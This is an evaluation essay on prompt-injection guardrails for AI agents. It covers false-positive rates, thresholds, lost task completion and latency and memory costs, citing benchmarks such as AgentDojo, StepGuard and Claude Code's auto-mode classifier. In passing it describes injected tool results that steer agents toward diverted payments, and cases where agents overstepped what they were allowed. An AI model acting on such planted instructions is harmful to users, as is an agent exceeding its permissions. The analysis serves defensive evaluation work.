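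Static tests are also easy to run and repeat, so a developer can run one after every change to see whether an old weakness has returned. A bad result is conclusive. If a guardrail lets through 20% of a fixed set of attacks, an adaptive attacker can do at least as well on those cases by reusing the same texts. If the guardrail blocks every attack, the result supports a narrower claim, such as "blocked all 949 of AgentDojo's standard attacks", with the version and date of the attack set. To claim more, a developer has to say who tried to break the guardrail, what they knew about it, and how many attempts they had.

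## What does a guardrail block by mistake?

Attack tests, whether static or adaptive, can't measure how a guardrail treats harmless content. A guardrail that blocked every payment would stop all the fraudulent ones, but it would also block the legitimate ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) point out that evaluators seldom measure false positives, although each one directly harms users. The false positive rate depends on the detection threshold and on the harmless items in the test. The harm from false positives depends on how many checks a task goes through and what happens after an alarm.

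### Choosing the threshold

Most classifiers give each text a score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also the false positive rate. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

*PromptShield* (2025) tested the detector PromptGuard at its default threshold of 0.5. PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts. When the researchers adjusted the threshold to keep false positives at 1% or below, it caught only 12.8% of the attacks. PromptGuard's developers had reported catching 71% at the same false positive rate on their own data, so the gap must come from the test data, not the choice of threshold.

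A good report plots recall against the false positive rate for every threshold, so that buyers can look up the recall at a rate they can tolerate. If a paper has room for only one number, it should be recall at a stated false positive rate. Many papers instead give the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. A guardrail can have a high area and still miss most attacks at the threshold it uses. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a report by Alias Robotics on its own small security model, gives an example. The model scored 165 attacks and 70 harmless texts with an area of 0.998, which is almost perfect. But at the threshold of 0.5, fixed before the test, it caught only 21 of the attacks. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught 88, and neither threshold produced false alarms. *CTO* rightly treats the lower threshold as a diagnostic only,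 because it came from looking at the test results.

Developers should choose the threshold on separate data and then freeze it. Shire and Kim did this for five training runs of the same DeBERTa-based detector, each with a different random seed. In each run, they picked the threshold with the highest F1, a score that combines recall and precision (the share of alarms that are real). The chosen thresholds still ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, while F1 on the test set stayed at about 0.99. The detector probably scores most ordinary texts so close to 0 or 1 that a wide range of thresholds works equally well, and small random differences between runs determine which one is chosen.

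Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate also requires a lot of harmless text. Shire and Kim's validation set has about 1,950 harmless items, so for a target rate of 0.1%, about two of them would determine the threshold.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents read one million tool results, of which 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless. A guardrail with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, 99% of the same guardrail's alarms would be real.

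| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 49.7% |

Raising recall from 99% to 100% would catch one more attack, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would prevent about 9,000 false alarms on harmless results. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to test 29,956 harmless items without a false alarm, according to the formula for zero events.

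Precision and accuracy figures from a benchmark don't carry over to traffic with a different share of attacks. In the comparison on Mozilla.ai's blog, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, the classifier Deepset caught practically every instruction planted in emails, with a precision of 0.64. Half the test items were attacks, so Deepset must have flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. With 1 attack in 10,000, only about one in 5,600 of its alarms would be real. (The harmless items were chat prompts, so the rate on ordinary emails could be higher or lower.)

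Accuracy can be even more misleading. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses emails from Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, where 0.814% of emails in the first phase fully succeeded. A model that predicted failure for all first-phase emails would be 99.2% accurate but would miss every successful attack.

### Many checks in one task

An agent may go through many checks before it finishes a task. The formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent checks, each with a false positive rate f:

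1 − (1 − f)^m

| False positive rate per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 33.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 8.5% | 35.9% | 83.1% | over 99.9% |

A guardrail with a 1% false positive rate per check will interrupt 18% of harmless tasks that involve 20 checks each. At 0.1%, it will interrupt 2%.

False alarms are rarely independent, because the same kinds of text tend to cause them. With 20 checks per task and a 1% false positive rate per check, the share of interrupted tasks could be as low as 1% if all the false alarms fell in the same few tasks, or as high as 20% if no task had more than one. Clustering lowers the overall share of interrupted tasks, but a user whose work involves the kinds of text that cause false alarms may find the agent useless.

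The 8.5% and 0.4% in the table are for the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which a classifier decides whether tool calls may run. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised the company's tests, the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and adding a second stage cut this to 0.4%. For a task with 20 checks, the chance of at least one mistaken interruption falls from 83% to 8%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic cases of data theft. With only 52 real cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

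Counting denials in real use doesn't show how many were mistaken. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions, and the post presents this as "evidence the classifier is doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checks has about a 10% chance of a denial even if nothing dangerous happens. Someone would have to review the denied calls to find out whether they were dangerous.

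### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Hard negatives are harmless texts that resemble attacks, such as a manual with an instruction to ignore a warning or a security article with a quoted injection. Office and coding agents are likely to read both often. A test with only ordinary harmless text can miss a serious false-positive problem, as Shire and Kim found with their DeBERTa detector at a threshold of 0.5.

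| Harmless text | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 1.2% |
| Prompts from public collections that touch on security, instructions or AI behaviour | 31.4% |
| Prompts written to resemble attacks | 48.1% |
| Hard negatives in an altered format | 81.1% |

Mislabelled attacks can't explain rates this high. A second person labelled a sample of 200 hard negatives without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels matched on whether the text was harmless in 199 cases. The last row is particularly relevant to agents because one of its three altered formats wraps the text in JSON, which many tools use for their results.

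Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the hard negatives from public collections. The lowest share the DeBERTa detector flagged at that F1 was 22.6%. In one of its five training runs, 32.1% of all the hard negatives scored 0.9 or higher, so most of the mistakes were far from borderline.

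Guardrails block harmless text partly because detectors react to single words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) inserted one word that is common in attacks into harmless text, and refusals rose by 40–50%, both in guard systems and in models trained to resist injections. Inserting other words had no such effect. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained to resist injections on 61 harmless samples containing words common in attacks. StruQ, which failed against every adaptive attack that Nasr and colleagues tested, refused about 70% of the samples, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. SecAlign refused at most 6.7% of the general samples but 45% to 65% of those that also mentioned security.

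Some guards do much better. NotInject is a public set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three such trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, compared with 0.88% and 2.65% for WildGuard. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. The percentages imply 113 prompts per group, so Granite flagged 2 prompts in the first group and 12 in the last. A guard that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score on NotInject, so the score is useful only alongside the guard's recall.

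Guardrails can also wrongly flag long documents, legal texts and technical documentation. *PIShield* (2025) found extremely high false positive rates for three detectors on long documents. In Shire and Kim's tests, a simple word-counting classifier flagged 25% of legal texts from the European Court of Human Rights but no medical texts. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), combined defenses flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly technical documentation that reads like instructions.

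Training on hard negatives reduces false positives, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds of prompts. When Shire and Kim added their own hard negatives to the training data, false positives nearly disappeared on similar prompts but stayed high on prompts from public collections. A developer who writes both the training and test examples could easily miss the remaining false positives. The test should include harmless text from another source, preferably the documents and tool results that the agent will handle.

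Hard negatives are a stress test. A guardrail's false positive rate in normal use depends on how common such text is, so its rate on hard negatives alone doesn't predict it. Shire and Kim's rates are 1.2% on ordinary text and 31.4% on security-related text. At those rates, the overall false positive rate would be about 1.5% if 1% of an agent's texts were security-related, and about 16% if half were, as they might be for a security team.

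### Stopping attacks by stopping the work

In the τ-bench test of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the classifier that stopped every attack also cut benign utility from 51.73% to 6.90%. If each false alarm ended the task, the classifier must have stopped 87% of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. In tasks with ten tool results each, a false positive rate of only 18% per result would be enough to do this.

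A guardrail can reach zero ASR without losing this much utility. On the same benchmark, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer also had an ASR of 0.00%, and its benign utility was 59.09%, higher than with no guardrail.

Mayoral-Vilches compared three guardrails on 32 AgentDojo tasks, running each task once without an attack and twice with one. Without a guardrail, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded. With a guardrail of fixed text patterns, none succeeded, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 runs with an attack, down from 42 without a guardrail. With a model's fast classifier as the guardrail, 4 attacks succeeded, and the number of tasks completed without an attack fell from 23 to 13 of 32. When the same model wrote out its verdicts, 2 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 22 of the 32 tasks without an attack.

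Ranking by ASR would put the fixed patterns first, but a difference of two attacks in 64 could easily be chance, and the difference in completed work is much larger. *StepGuard* reports a similar result on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests that includes harmless tasks for comparison. The guard model ShieldAgent had the lowest score for malicious actions, 1.3 compared with 22.8 for the unguarded agent, but it also cut completion of the harmless tasks from 70.9% to 18.7%.

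### Lost tasks without false alarms

An agent can complete fewer tasks with a guardrail even when the guardrail's false positive rate is zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.00% for the Sanitizer on AgentDojo, but benign utility fell by 9 to 15 points, depending on which of their results is used. They found nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. In seven of these, the Sanitizer had kept all the necessary information and the agent made a mistake. In the other two, the Sanitizer had removed something the agent needed.

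Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from random variation in the agent. This is plausible for individual tasks, but random variation should improve about as many tasks as it harms. A net loss suggests that the rewriting caused some of the harm even where it kept the facts, perhaps by changing a format or leaving out context. Evaluators could check this by running the unguarded agent twice and counting how many tasks get worse the second time.

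The 0.00% false positive rate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own examples of lost tasks. In one, the Sanitizer marks the December bill as unsafe, although nobody has tampered with it. In the other, a tool returns an account number while the agent is updating the user's details. The Sanitizer flags the number as a possible diversion of funds because it differs from the landlord's account in the request, and returns an empty result. The guardrail altered harmless items in both cases, so the 0.00% must rest on other data or on a narrower definition of a false positive.

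Correct alarms can also keep an agent from completing its task. In an offline test adapted from *LivePI*, Mayoral-Vilches put each attack in the same tool result as three facts that the user had asked for, so blocking the result also removed the facts. With a larger model from the same company, the guardrail blocked 145 of 165 attacks and none of the 70 harmless results. Runs in which the agent made unrequested tool calls fell from 11 to 3, but runs in which it reported all three facts fell from 154 to 17.

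With another model, Qwen3.5-4B, the guardrail only made results worse. The unguarded agent made no unrequested tool calls and reported the facts in all 165 attacked runs. With the guardrail, it reported the facts in only 144, because the guardrail correctly detected 21 attacks that the agent would have ignored anyway.

### Blocking, rewriting and asking the user

Blocking is the easiest response to measure because it leaves a clear record. When a guardrail blocks a document, the agent loses the rest of the document along with the suspicious part. The agent may find another way to finish the task, but often it can't.

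Rewriting keeps the rest of the document, which partly explains why the Sanitizer preserves more utility than a classifier that blocks, but mistakes in rewriting are harder to notice. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants hotels in Paris and London for at most 500 a day, and the agent asks a tool for the prices of four named hotels. The Minimizer, which is only supposed to remove unnecessary private information, replaced the four names with Le Meurice, the Ritz Paris, the Savoy and Claridge's. It blocked nothing and raised no alarm, so a count of blocked calls would miss the error. Evaluators need to compare the text before and after rewriting and count any change that matters to the task.

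If a guardrail asks the user instead of blocking an action, the user can dismiss a false alarm with a click and the task can continue. But people stop paying attention when nearly every action they're asked about turns out to be harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the 97% alone doesn't show that people approve dangerous ones.

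Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic swapped a dangerous command into an ordinary permission prompt shown to 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The company's classifier caught it 89% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the low human rate is a reason not to count "asked the user" as a successful defense. If a guardrail detects 99% of attacks and users reject 13.6% of those attacks, the two together stop only about 13%. Users might do better if the guardrail asked them less often, which is another reason to want a low false positive rate.

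### What StepGuard's averages combine

StepGuard reduced average ASR from 23.15% to 5.25% and average utility from 81.5% to 78.7% across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with more dynamic tasks. ASR fell by 77.3% in relative terms and 17.9 points in absolute terms, compared with 2.8 points for utility. This is still a good trade, but the two benchmarks gave quite different results.

| Benchmark | Attack measure, no guard | Attack measure, StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | Harmless tasks completed, StepGuard |
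|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 | 1.2 | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2 | 9.3 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

(The attack measure is ASR in the first two rows and a score for malicious actions in the third.)

On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped nearly all the attacks without measurably changing utility, since the one-point rise is about one task in 97. On AgentDyn, it stopped just over half the attacks and reduced utility by 6.6 points. The headline average loss of 2.8 points leaves out AgentHarm, where the loss was 18.1 points. Including AgentHarm would raise the average loss to 7.9 points.

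StepGuard's training method suggests that false positives may be reduced with only a small increase in successful attacks. During training, it gives more weight to whichever class of actions, safe or unsafe, the guard classifies less accurately. Compared with training without this weighting, utility was 5.4 points higher on AgentDojo and 6.7 points higher on AgentDyn, while ASR was 0.3 points higher on each.

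False positives remain a problem outside those benchmarks. On 100 recorded, hand-labelled agent runs, 50 safe and 50 unsafe, StepGuard wrongly flagged 12 of the safe runs (24%) and caught 88% of the unsafe ones. Half of the safe runs contained an attack that the agent hadn't acted on, which makes this a harder test than ordinary traffic. None of the tests used adaptive attackers.

### Counting tasks that are both safe and completed

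A good score on either ASR or utility under attack can be misleading on its own. It helps to also report the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task and the attacker fails. AgentDojo's version of utility under attack is close to this, but studies define utility under attack differently, so the joint measure should have its own name, such as the safe completion rate.

Readers usually can't calculate the safe completion rate from the separate completion and attack success rates. If U is the share of attacked tasks completed and A is the ASR, the safe completion rate lies between U − A (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of U and 1 − A. For the unguarded agent on τ-bench, U is 47.40% and A is 56.09%, so the safe completion rate could be anywhere from 0% to 43.9%. With the classifier, it is exactly 5.65%, because no attack succeeded and the agent completed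 5.65% of the attacked tasks. The published figures therefore don't show whether the agent safely completed more tasks with the classifier than without it.

A guardrail can prevent every attack from succeeding and still leave fewer runs both safe and completed than having no guardrail. In Mayoral-Vilches's AgentDojo test, the unguarded agent completed 42 of 64 attacked tasks, and 16 attacks succeeded. Even if all 16 succeeded in completed runs, at least 26 runs were both safe and completed. With the fixed patterns, no attacks succeeded, but only 18 runs were both safe and completed.

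Mayoral-Vilches also reports the joint count directly for some unguarded agents. One of them, alias3-mini, completed 55 of 64 attacked tasks, 48 of them securely. The other 7 match the total number of successful attacks, so in every run where an attack succeeded, the user still got what they had asked for and had little reason to suspect anything.

An unpaid bill and a stolen payment lower the safe completion rate equally, so evaluators should also publish the number of runs with each combination of outcomes. They should report benign utility separately, because most real tasks involve no attack. If each task involved 20 tool results and 1 result in 10,000 were malicious, about 200 of every 100,000 tasks would encounter an attack. At the rates in Mayoral-Vilches's test, the fast classifier would prevent about 38 successful attacks and lose about 31,000 harmless tasks, or roughly 830 tasks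 for each attack prevented. The version that writes out its verdicts would lose about 70 tasks per attack prevented, although that estimate rests on a single lost task out of 32. Losing 830 tasks to prevent one attack could be worthwhile if the attack would empty a company's bank account, but probably not if it would send an innocuous email to a stranger.

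## What does a guardrail cost in time, memory and processor use?

A guardrail uses time and computing power on every check, including checks on harmless content. One check can take from a quarter of a millisecond to several seconds, depending on the guardrail. Published figures are hard to compare because some cover a single check and others a whole task.

### What to measure

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of guardrails against jailbreaks, measure two costs, each as the difference between a guarded and an unguarded system:

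extra delay = average response time with the guardrail − average response time without it

extra GPU memory = peak GPU memory with the guardrail − peak GPU memory without it

A GPU is the type of processor that runs most language models. Operators also pay for things that these two measures miss:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| CPU time | seconds of work on the ordinary processor, added up over all its cores |
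| Resident memory | ordinary memory (RAM) that the guardrail's program occupies |
| Throughput under load | checks completed per second when many agents send them at once |
| Extra tokens | additional text, counted in word fragments, that language models read and write |

Delay and CPU time can differ widely. A check that keeps eight cores busy for 0.1 seconds uses 0.8 seconds of CPU time, while one that waits two seconds for a remote model uses almost none. A guardrail that calls a model on another company's servers uses no GPU memory on the operator's machine, but the operator pays for the tokens.

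### One check, one step, one task

The delay per check is the time one call to the guardrail takes. A step is one call to the agent's model and the tool run that follows, so it may include an output check on the tool call and an input check on the result. The delay per task covers every step, including any extra steps the guardrail causes.

In the December bill task, the agent reads a file, makes a payment and writes a reply. A guardrail that checks the user's message, both tool calls, both results and the reply runs six times. At half a second per check, the guardrail adds three seconds. If it wrongly removes the amount from the bill and the agent opens the file again, the task takes even longer, and that extra time can't be predicted from the delay per check.

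Bhagwatkar and colleagues timed the agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without attacks, the unguarded agent took 511 seconds and the agent with their Sanitizer took 1,697 seconds. If those totals cover the benchmark's 97 user tasks, the average time per task rose from 5.3 to 17.5 seconds, a factor of 3.3. The guarded agent also completed fewer tasks, so the time per completed task rose by a larger factor, 3.7, from 6.3 to 23.6 seconds. This second estimate also relies on the benign utility (the share of tasks completed without attacks) in their main results.

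Much depends on whether the agent has to wait. With a blocking check, the agent does nothing until the verdict arrives, so the guardrail's time g is added to the model's time m. A parallel check runs while the model works, and the user waits only for the slower of the two:

blocking: g + m

parallel: the larger of g and m

If the model takes 2 seconds and the check takes 0.5, the total is 2.5 seconds with a blocking check and 2 seconds with a parallel one. SelfDefend, one of the guardrails Wang and colleagues tested, runs in parallel. A second copy of the model examines the request while the first one answers it, and the extra delay was negligible.

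Running a guardrail in parallel with the model reduces waiting time but not computation, and if the guardrail blocks the request, the model's work is wasted. For an agent, the surrounding program must also hold back every risky tool call until the verdict arrives, because some actions, such as payments, may be impossible to reverse. Checks on replies can overlap less with the model's work, since the text has to exist first. Wang and colleagues found that the same guard model consistently caused more delay when it checked replies than when it checked requests. Checking the full reply before showing it also stops the user from reading as the model writes, which a comparison of total times doesn't show.

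When one check has to wait for another, their delays add up. In the AgentDojo totals, the Minimizer alone added 746 seconds and the Sanitizer alone added 1,186. Together they added 1,874 seconds, close to the 1,933-second sum of their separate delays.

### Why the slowest checks matter

An average can hide a few very slow checks, so engineers also report percentiles. Half of all checks finish within the p50 (median) delay, 95% within the p95 delay, and 99% within the p99 delay.

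Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, describe software that splits an overloaded agent into several smaller ones. It includes a guardrail that uses text patterns to search the agent's memory for passwords, bank details and similar data. They timed it 10,000 times in each condition, with these results in microseconds:

| Condition | Mean | p50 | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
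| No guardrail | 12.4 | 11.8 | 18.7 | 23.4 |
| Guardrail, nothing removed | 241.1 | 223.5 | 298.8 | 351.8 |
| Guardrail, one item removed | 237.0 | 216.1 | 327.4 | 402.5 |

When the guardrail removes something, the mean is slightly lower but the p99 is 14% higher, so someone who saw only the means would conclude that removal adds no overhead.

A delay that affects one check in a hundred affects many more than one task in a hundred. In a task with 24 independent checks, the chance of at least one delay beyond the p99 is:

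1 − 0.99^24 = 21%

If a task runs 24 independent checks, there is a 71% chance that at least one takes longer than the p95. A developer who wants at most 1% of such tasks to contain a check slower than the reported percentile has to look at the p99.96 of individual checks. Slow checks, like false alarms, tend to cluster, for example when a server is busy or a document is long, so in practice fewer tasks may be affected. The best solution is to publish percentiles for whole tasks as well as for individual checks.

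Percentiles can't be added or subtracted like averages. Subtracting 23.4 from 351.8 in the table doesn't give the p99 of the guardrail's own delay, because the runs that were slow without the guardrail may not be the same ones that were slow with it. An evaluator has to time the guardrail separately within each run to get that figure.

A p99 also requires many measurements. If a test has 100 checks, there is a 37% chance that none of them is slower than the true p99. By the zero-event formula, it takes 299 checks to be 95% sure of seeing at least one that is slower. Sidik and colleagues measured 10,000 runs, about 100 of which would be slower than the p99, and that is plenty. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so a p99 for whole tasks based on them would depend only on the slowest task.

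The slowest checks also affect security. If a developer sets the guardrail's time limit at its p99 delay, 1% of checks will time out, and about a fifth of tasks with 24 checks will have at least one timeout. When a check times out, a fail-open guardrail lets the unchecked content through, and a fail-closed one interrupts the work.

### From microseconds to most of a minute

Published delays vary enormously. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat guardrail in which language-model agents compare messages and replies with a growing library of known jailbreaks. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, which protects agents from instructions hidden in tool descriptions, and compares it with Progent and DRIFT. DRIFT plans the task in advance, checks each step against the plan and sanitizes tool results.

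| Guardrail | What the time covers | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns (Sidik and colleagues) | one check | 0.0002 s |
| Most guardrails tested by Wang and colleagues | one chat reply | up to about 0.5 s |
| GuardrailAgent, input side | one user message | 6.8 s |
| GuardrailAgent, output side | one chat reply | 3.6 s |
| Progent | one AgentDojo task | 0.9 s |
| Sanitizer | one AgentDojo task | 12.2 s |
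| Tool-Guard | one AgentDojo task | 18.4 s |
| DRIFT | one AgentDojo task | 45.2 s |

The last four rows are averages for tasks without attacks. The Sanitizer ran with GPT-4o and the other three with GPT-4o-mini, so its row isn't directly comparable with theirs.

Running the pattern check 24 times would add about 6 milliseconds to a task. Sidik and colleagues timed it with a mock model that returns an answer at once. This is a good way to isolate the time the patterns take, but they don't name the processor or give the length of the text searched. A pattern search usually takes longer on longer text, so the result may not apply to an agent with a large memory.

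The mock model gives a misleading time for another component in the same test, which asks a language model to repair failed tool calls. This component averaged 256 microseconds only because the mock model responded instantly, and a real call would usually take thousands of times longer. In a small test with a real model and real Python tools, the full system took 2.7 seconds per task, compared with 1.4 for a single agent, because it added a step where a separate agent diagnoses the fault. The paper's headline overhead of under 500 microseconds therefore covers only the checks, not the full system's running time.

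GuardrailAgent adds 10.4 seconds to a harmless exchange that goes through both stages. Chang and colleagues report using an RTX 4090 GPU, but most of the delay is the wait for a remote model, GPT-4.1-mini. Knowing the GPU therefore does little to predict the delay, which will vary with the connection and how busy the provider is. The reported times are averages, so they don't show how much the delay varies. Chang and colleagues didn't design the system for tool results. If an agent used the input side to check 24 of them, one after another, it would add 163 seconds.

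Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe their Sanitizer as 2.5 times as fast as CaMeL, the restricted interpreter with security policies. On attacked runs in AgentDojo's Banking and Slack suites, the agent took 3,348 seconds with the Sanitizer and 8,417 with CaMeL. The runs without attacks are more relevant to an agent that is rarely attacked, and on those CaMeL took only 20% longer (839 seconds against 700).

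The comparison also has no undefended agent, which makes the Sanitizer's overhead look small, although it more than tripled the running time on the whole benchmark. The totals are a little uncertain too. Dividing them by the reported averages per run gives about 121 attacked runs for the Sanitizer and 129 for CaMeL, while the original versions of the two suites have 249 pairs. The two defenses may therefore not have been tested on exactly the same cases.

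### More tokens or more waiting?

Tool-Guard shows why a report needs both tokens and time. These are the results for AgentDojo without attacks, with the times averaged over the four suites:

| Defense | Tokens for all tasks | Relative to no defense | Time per task | Relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 million | 1.0 | 6.9 s | 1.0 |
| Tool-Guard | 1.22 million | 1.5 | 25.2 s | 3.7 |
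| Progent | 3.07 million | 3.7 | 7.7 s | 1.1 |
| DRIFT | 3.45 million | 4.1 | 52.1 s | 7.6 |

Tool-Guard uses less than half as many tokens as Progent but takes more than three times as long, probably because of how many model calls have to wait for one another. At each step, the agent's model plans twice, each time with a different part of the tool list. Two further calls then check whether the chosen action fits the task and whether its arguments come from a legitimate source. The unguarded agent needs only one call, so making four would account for most of the extra time if they run one after another. Extra text in a prompt adds much less time, because a model can process its whole input at once but has to write its output one token at a time.

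In their summary, Shi and colleagues emphasise the modest increase in tokens, which adds to the bill. But they also report a 3.7-fold increase in time, which a user waiting for an answer would notice.

Token counts from different papers can disagree even for the same defense on the same benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted input tokens per task, and Shi and colleagues counted all tokens:

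| Defense | Bhagwatkar and colleagues, relative to no defense | Shi and colleagues, relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 1.6 | 3.5 |

The tool filter is by far the more expensive of the two defenses in one paper and saves money in the other. This may be partly because Bhagwatkar and colleagues left tool descriptions out of their token counts for every defense, since the model's interface doesn't show how many tokens they take up. A tool filter saves tokens mainly by removing those descriptions, so they counted the tokens the filter uses but not most of the tokens it saves. The gap between the two papers' results for repeating the prompt has no such obvious cause, although they used different models.

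Input and output tokens also need separate totals. With the Sanitizer, the average task used 2,036 input tokens and 1,675 output tokens, compared with 3,764 and 303 without it. The total fell by 9%, but if an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the bill rises by 76%. The fall in input is surprising, since a second model has to read every tool result. Either the rewritten results were much shorter than the originals, or the count omitted some of what the agent read.

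Averages can mislead for tokens as they do for time. CaMeL's mean was 13,463 input tokens per task and its median only 3,643, so a few very expensive tasks dominate the mean. Relative to the undefended agent, CaMeL used 3.6 times the input tokens by the means and 1.8 times by the medians. (The paper's text gives 2.82 for the median task, which doesn't match its own table.)

GuardrailAgent's input stage reads about 8,500 tokens and writes 1,600 for each message, which costs about $0.006. A message that also goes through the output stage, as a harmless one normally does, costs about $0.009 in total, or $9,000 per million messages.

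### Checking only the risky steps

One way to reduce these costs is to run the expensive check less often. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use a cheap test to decide when a sanitizer is needed. The test runs only when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or writing a file. It measures how much each part of the input contributed to the choice of that action:

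contribution of X = log P(action, given everything) − log P(action, given everything except X)

The system divides this score by the length of the action's text, so long tool calls don't get larger scores. When a user asks for a payment, removing the request should make the payment much less likely. If removing a tool result has a larger effect than removing the request, that result may contain an injection. The system then has a language model clean the result, hides the agent's later reasoning and asks the agent to choose again. Developers can add a safety margin, which makes the system run this cleaning step more often.

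Kim and colleagues report delays in harmless tasks close to those of an undefended agent. In their conference slides, *Causal Armor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), they put the time the test takes at 10% of a single call to the agent's model. That would be 0.2 seconds for a 2-second call and 1 second for a 10-second call, so the percentage is useful only to readers who know how long the call takes.

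The guardrail also needs a lot of computing despite the short delay. The agent's own model often can't provide the necessary probabilities, so a smaller model, such as the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, calculates them. After 20 tool results, this model must process 22 versions of the input: the full text, one without the user's request, and 20 that each leave out one tool result. A GPU with spare capacity can process them together, which keeps the delay short. On a GPU that many agents share, the extra work would slow down other checks.

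### How much memory a guard model needs

Most models store each parameter in 2 bytes, so a guard with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB of memory to hold them before it processes any text.

| Parameters | Example | Memory at 2 bytes each | Memory at 1 byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | Prompt Guard | 0.17 GB | 0.09 GB |
| 7 billion | first version of Llama Guard | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| 8 billion | guard built on Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB |
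| 12 billion | Gemma 3 12B, as in CausalArmor | 24 GB | 12 GB |

Storing each parameter in 1 byte halves the memory but can change some of the guard's verdicts, so the developer has to repeat the accuracy tests on the smaller version.

A language model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of checks running at once. For each token, Llama 3 8B keeps two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, the total is:

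2 × 1,024 × 32 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

An 8,000-token document therefore takes about 1 GB, and 16 such documents at once take about 17 GB, more than the model itself. Memory measured with one short prompt would leave out nearly all of this.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each guardrail they tested added to peak GPU memory. Three added almost nothing. Prompt Guard is a very small classifier, while SmoothLLM and GradientCuff use the protected model instead of loading another one. Reusing the protected model saves memory but not necessarily time, and GradientCuff was one of the slowest guardrails tested.

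GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, used the most memory and was among the slowest. Judging by the paper's relative scores, it used roughly 3.5 times as much extra memory as Llama Guard. Its parameter count alone can't explain this, because even the largest version has only 8 billion parameters. Longer texts may be part of the reason, and so may the software that runs the model, since some programs reserve most of a GPU's memory when they start, whether or not the model needs it. Evaluators should therefore publish that software's settings along with peak memory use.

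The delays in this test were measured on an H800, a powerful data-centre GPU. At 4 bytes per parameter, Prompt Guard would need only about 0.34 GB of RAM on an office computer, but its negligible delay on the H800 doesn't show how fast it would run on that computer's ordinary processor. Anyone who plans to run a small classifier on such a processor has to time it on the intended machine, with documents of realistic length.

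Including overhead in an overall score can also distort the ranking. Wang and colleagues averaged two security scores, delay, memory use and false positives into one score for each guardrail. Prompt Guard ranked first, even though it let through 60% of the jailbreak attempts on average. An operator with plenty of computing power would probably prefer a slower guardrail that catches more.

### Measuring on an idle machine

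A throughput test can miss a guardrail's overhead if the test machine has spare processor capacity. *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a server that uses only 10% of its processor's capacity. If a guardrail doubles the work per request, the server uses 20% and still answers every request, so its throughput doesn't change. But the number of requests it could handle at full capacity halves.

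They recommend keeping the processor fully busy during the test, or reporting the change in processor load. Evaluators should also try a range of loads. If throughput is still rising in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests when the test ends, the machine hasn't reached its limit.

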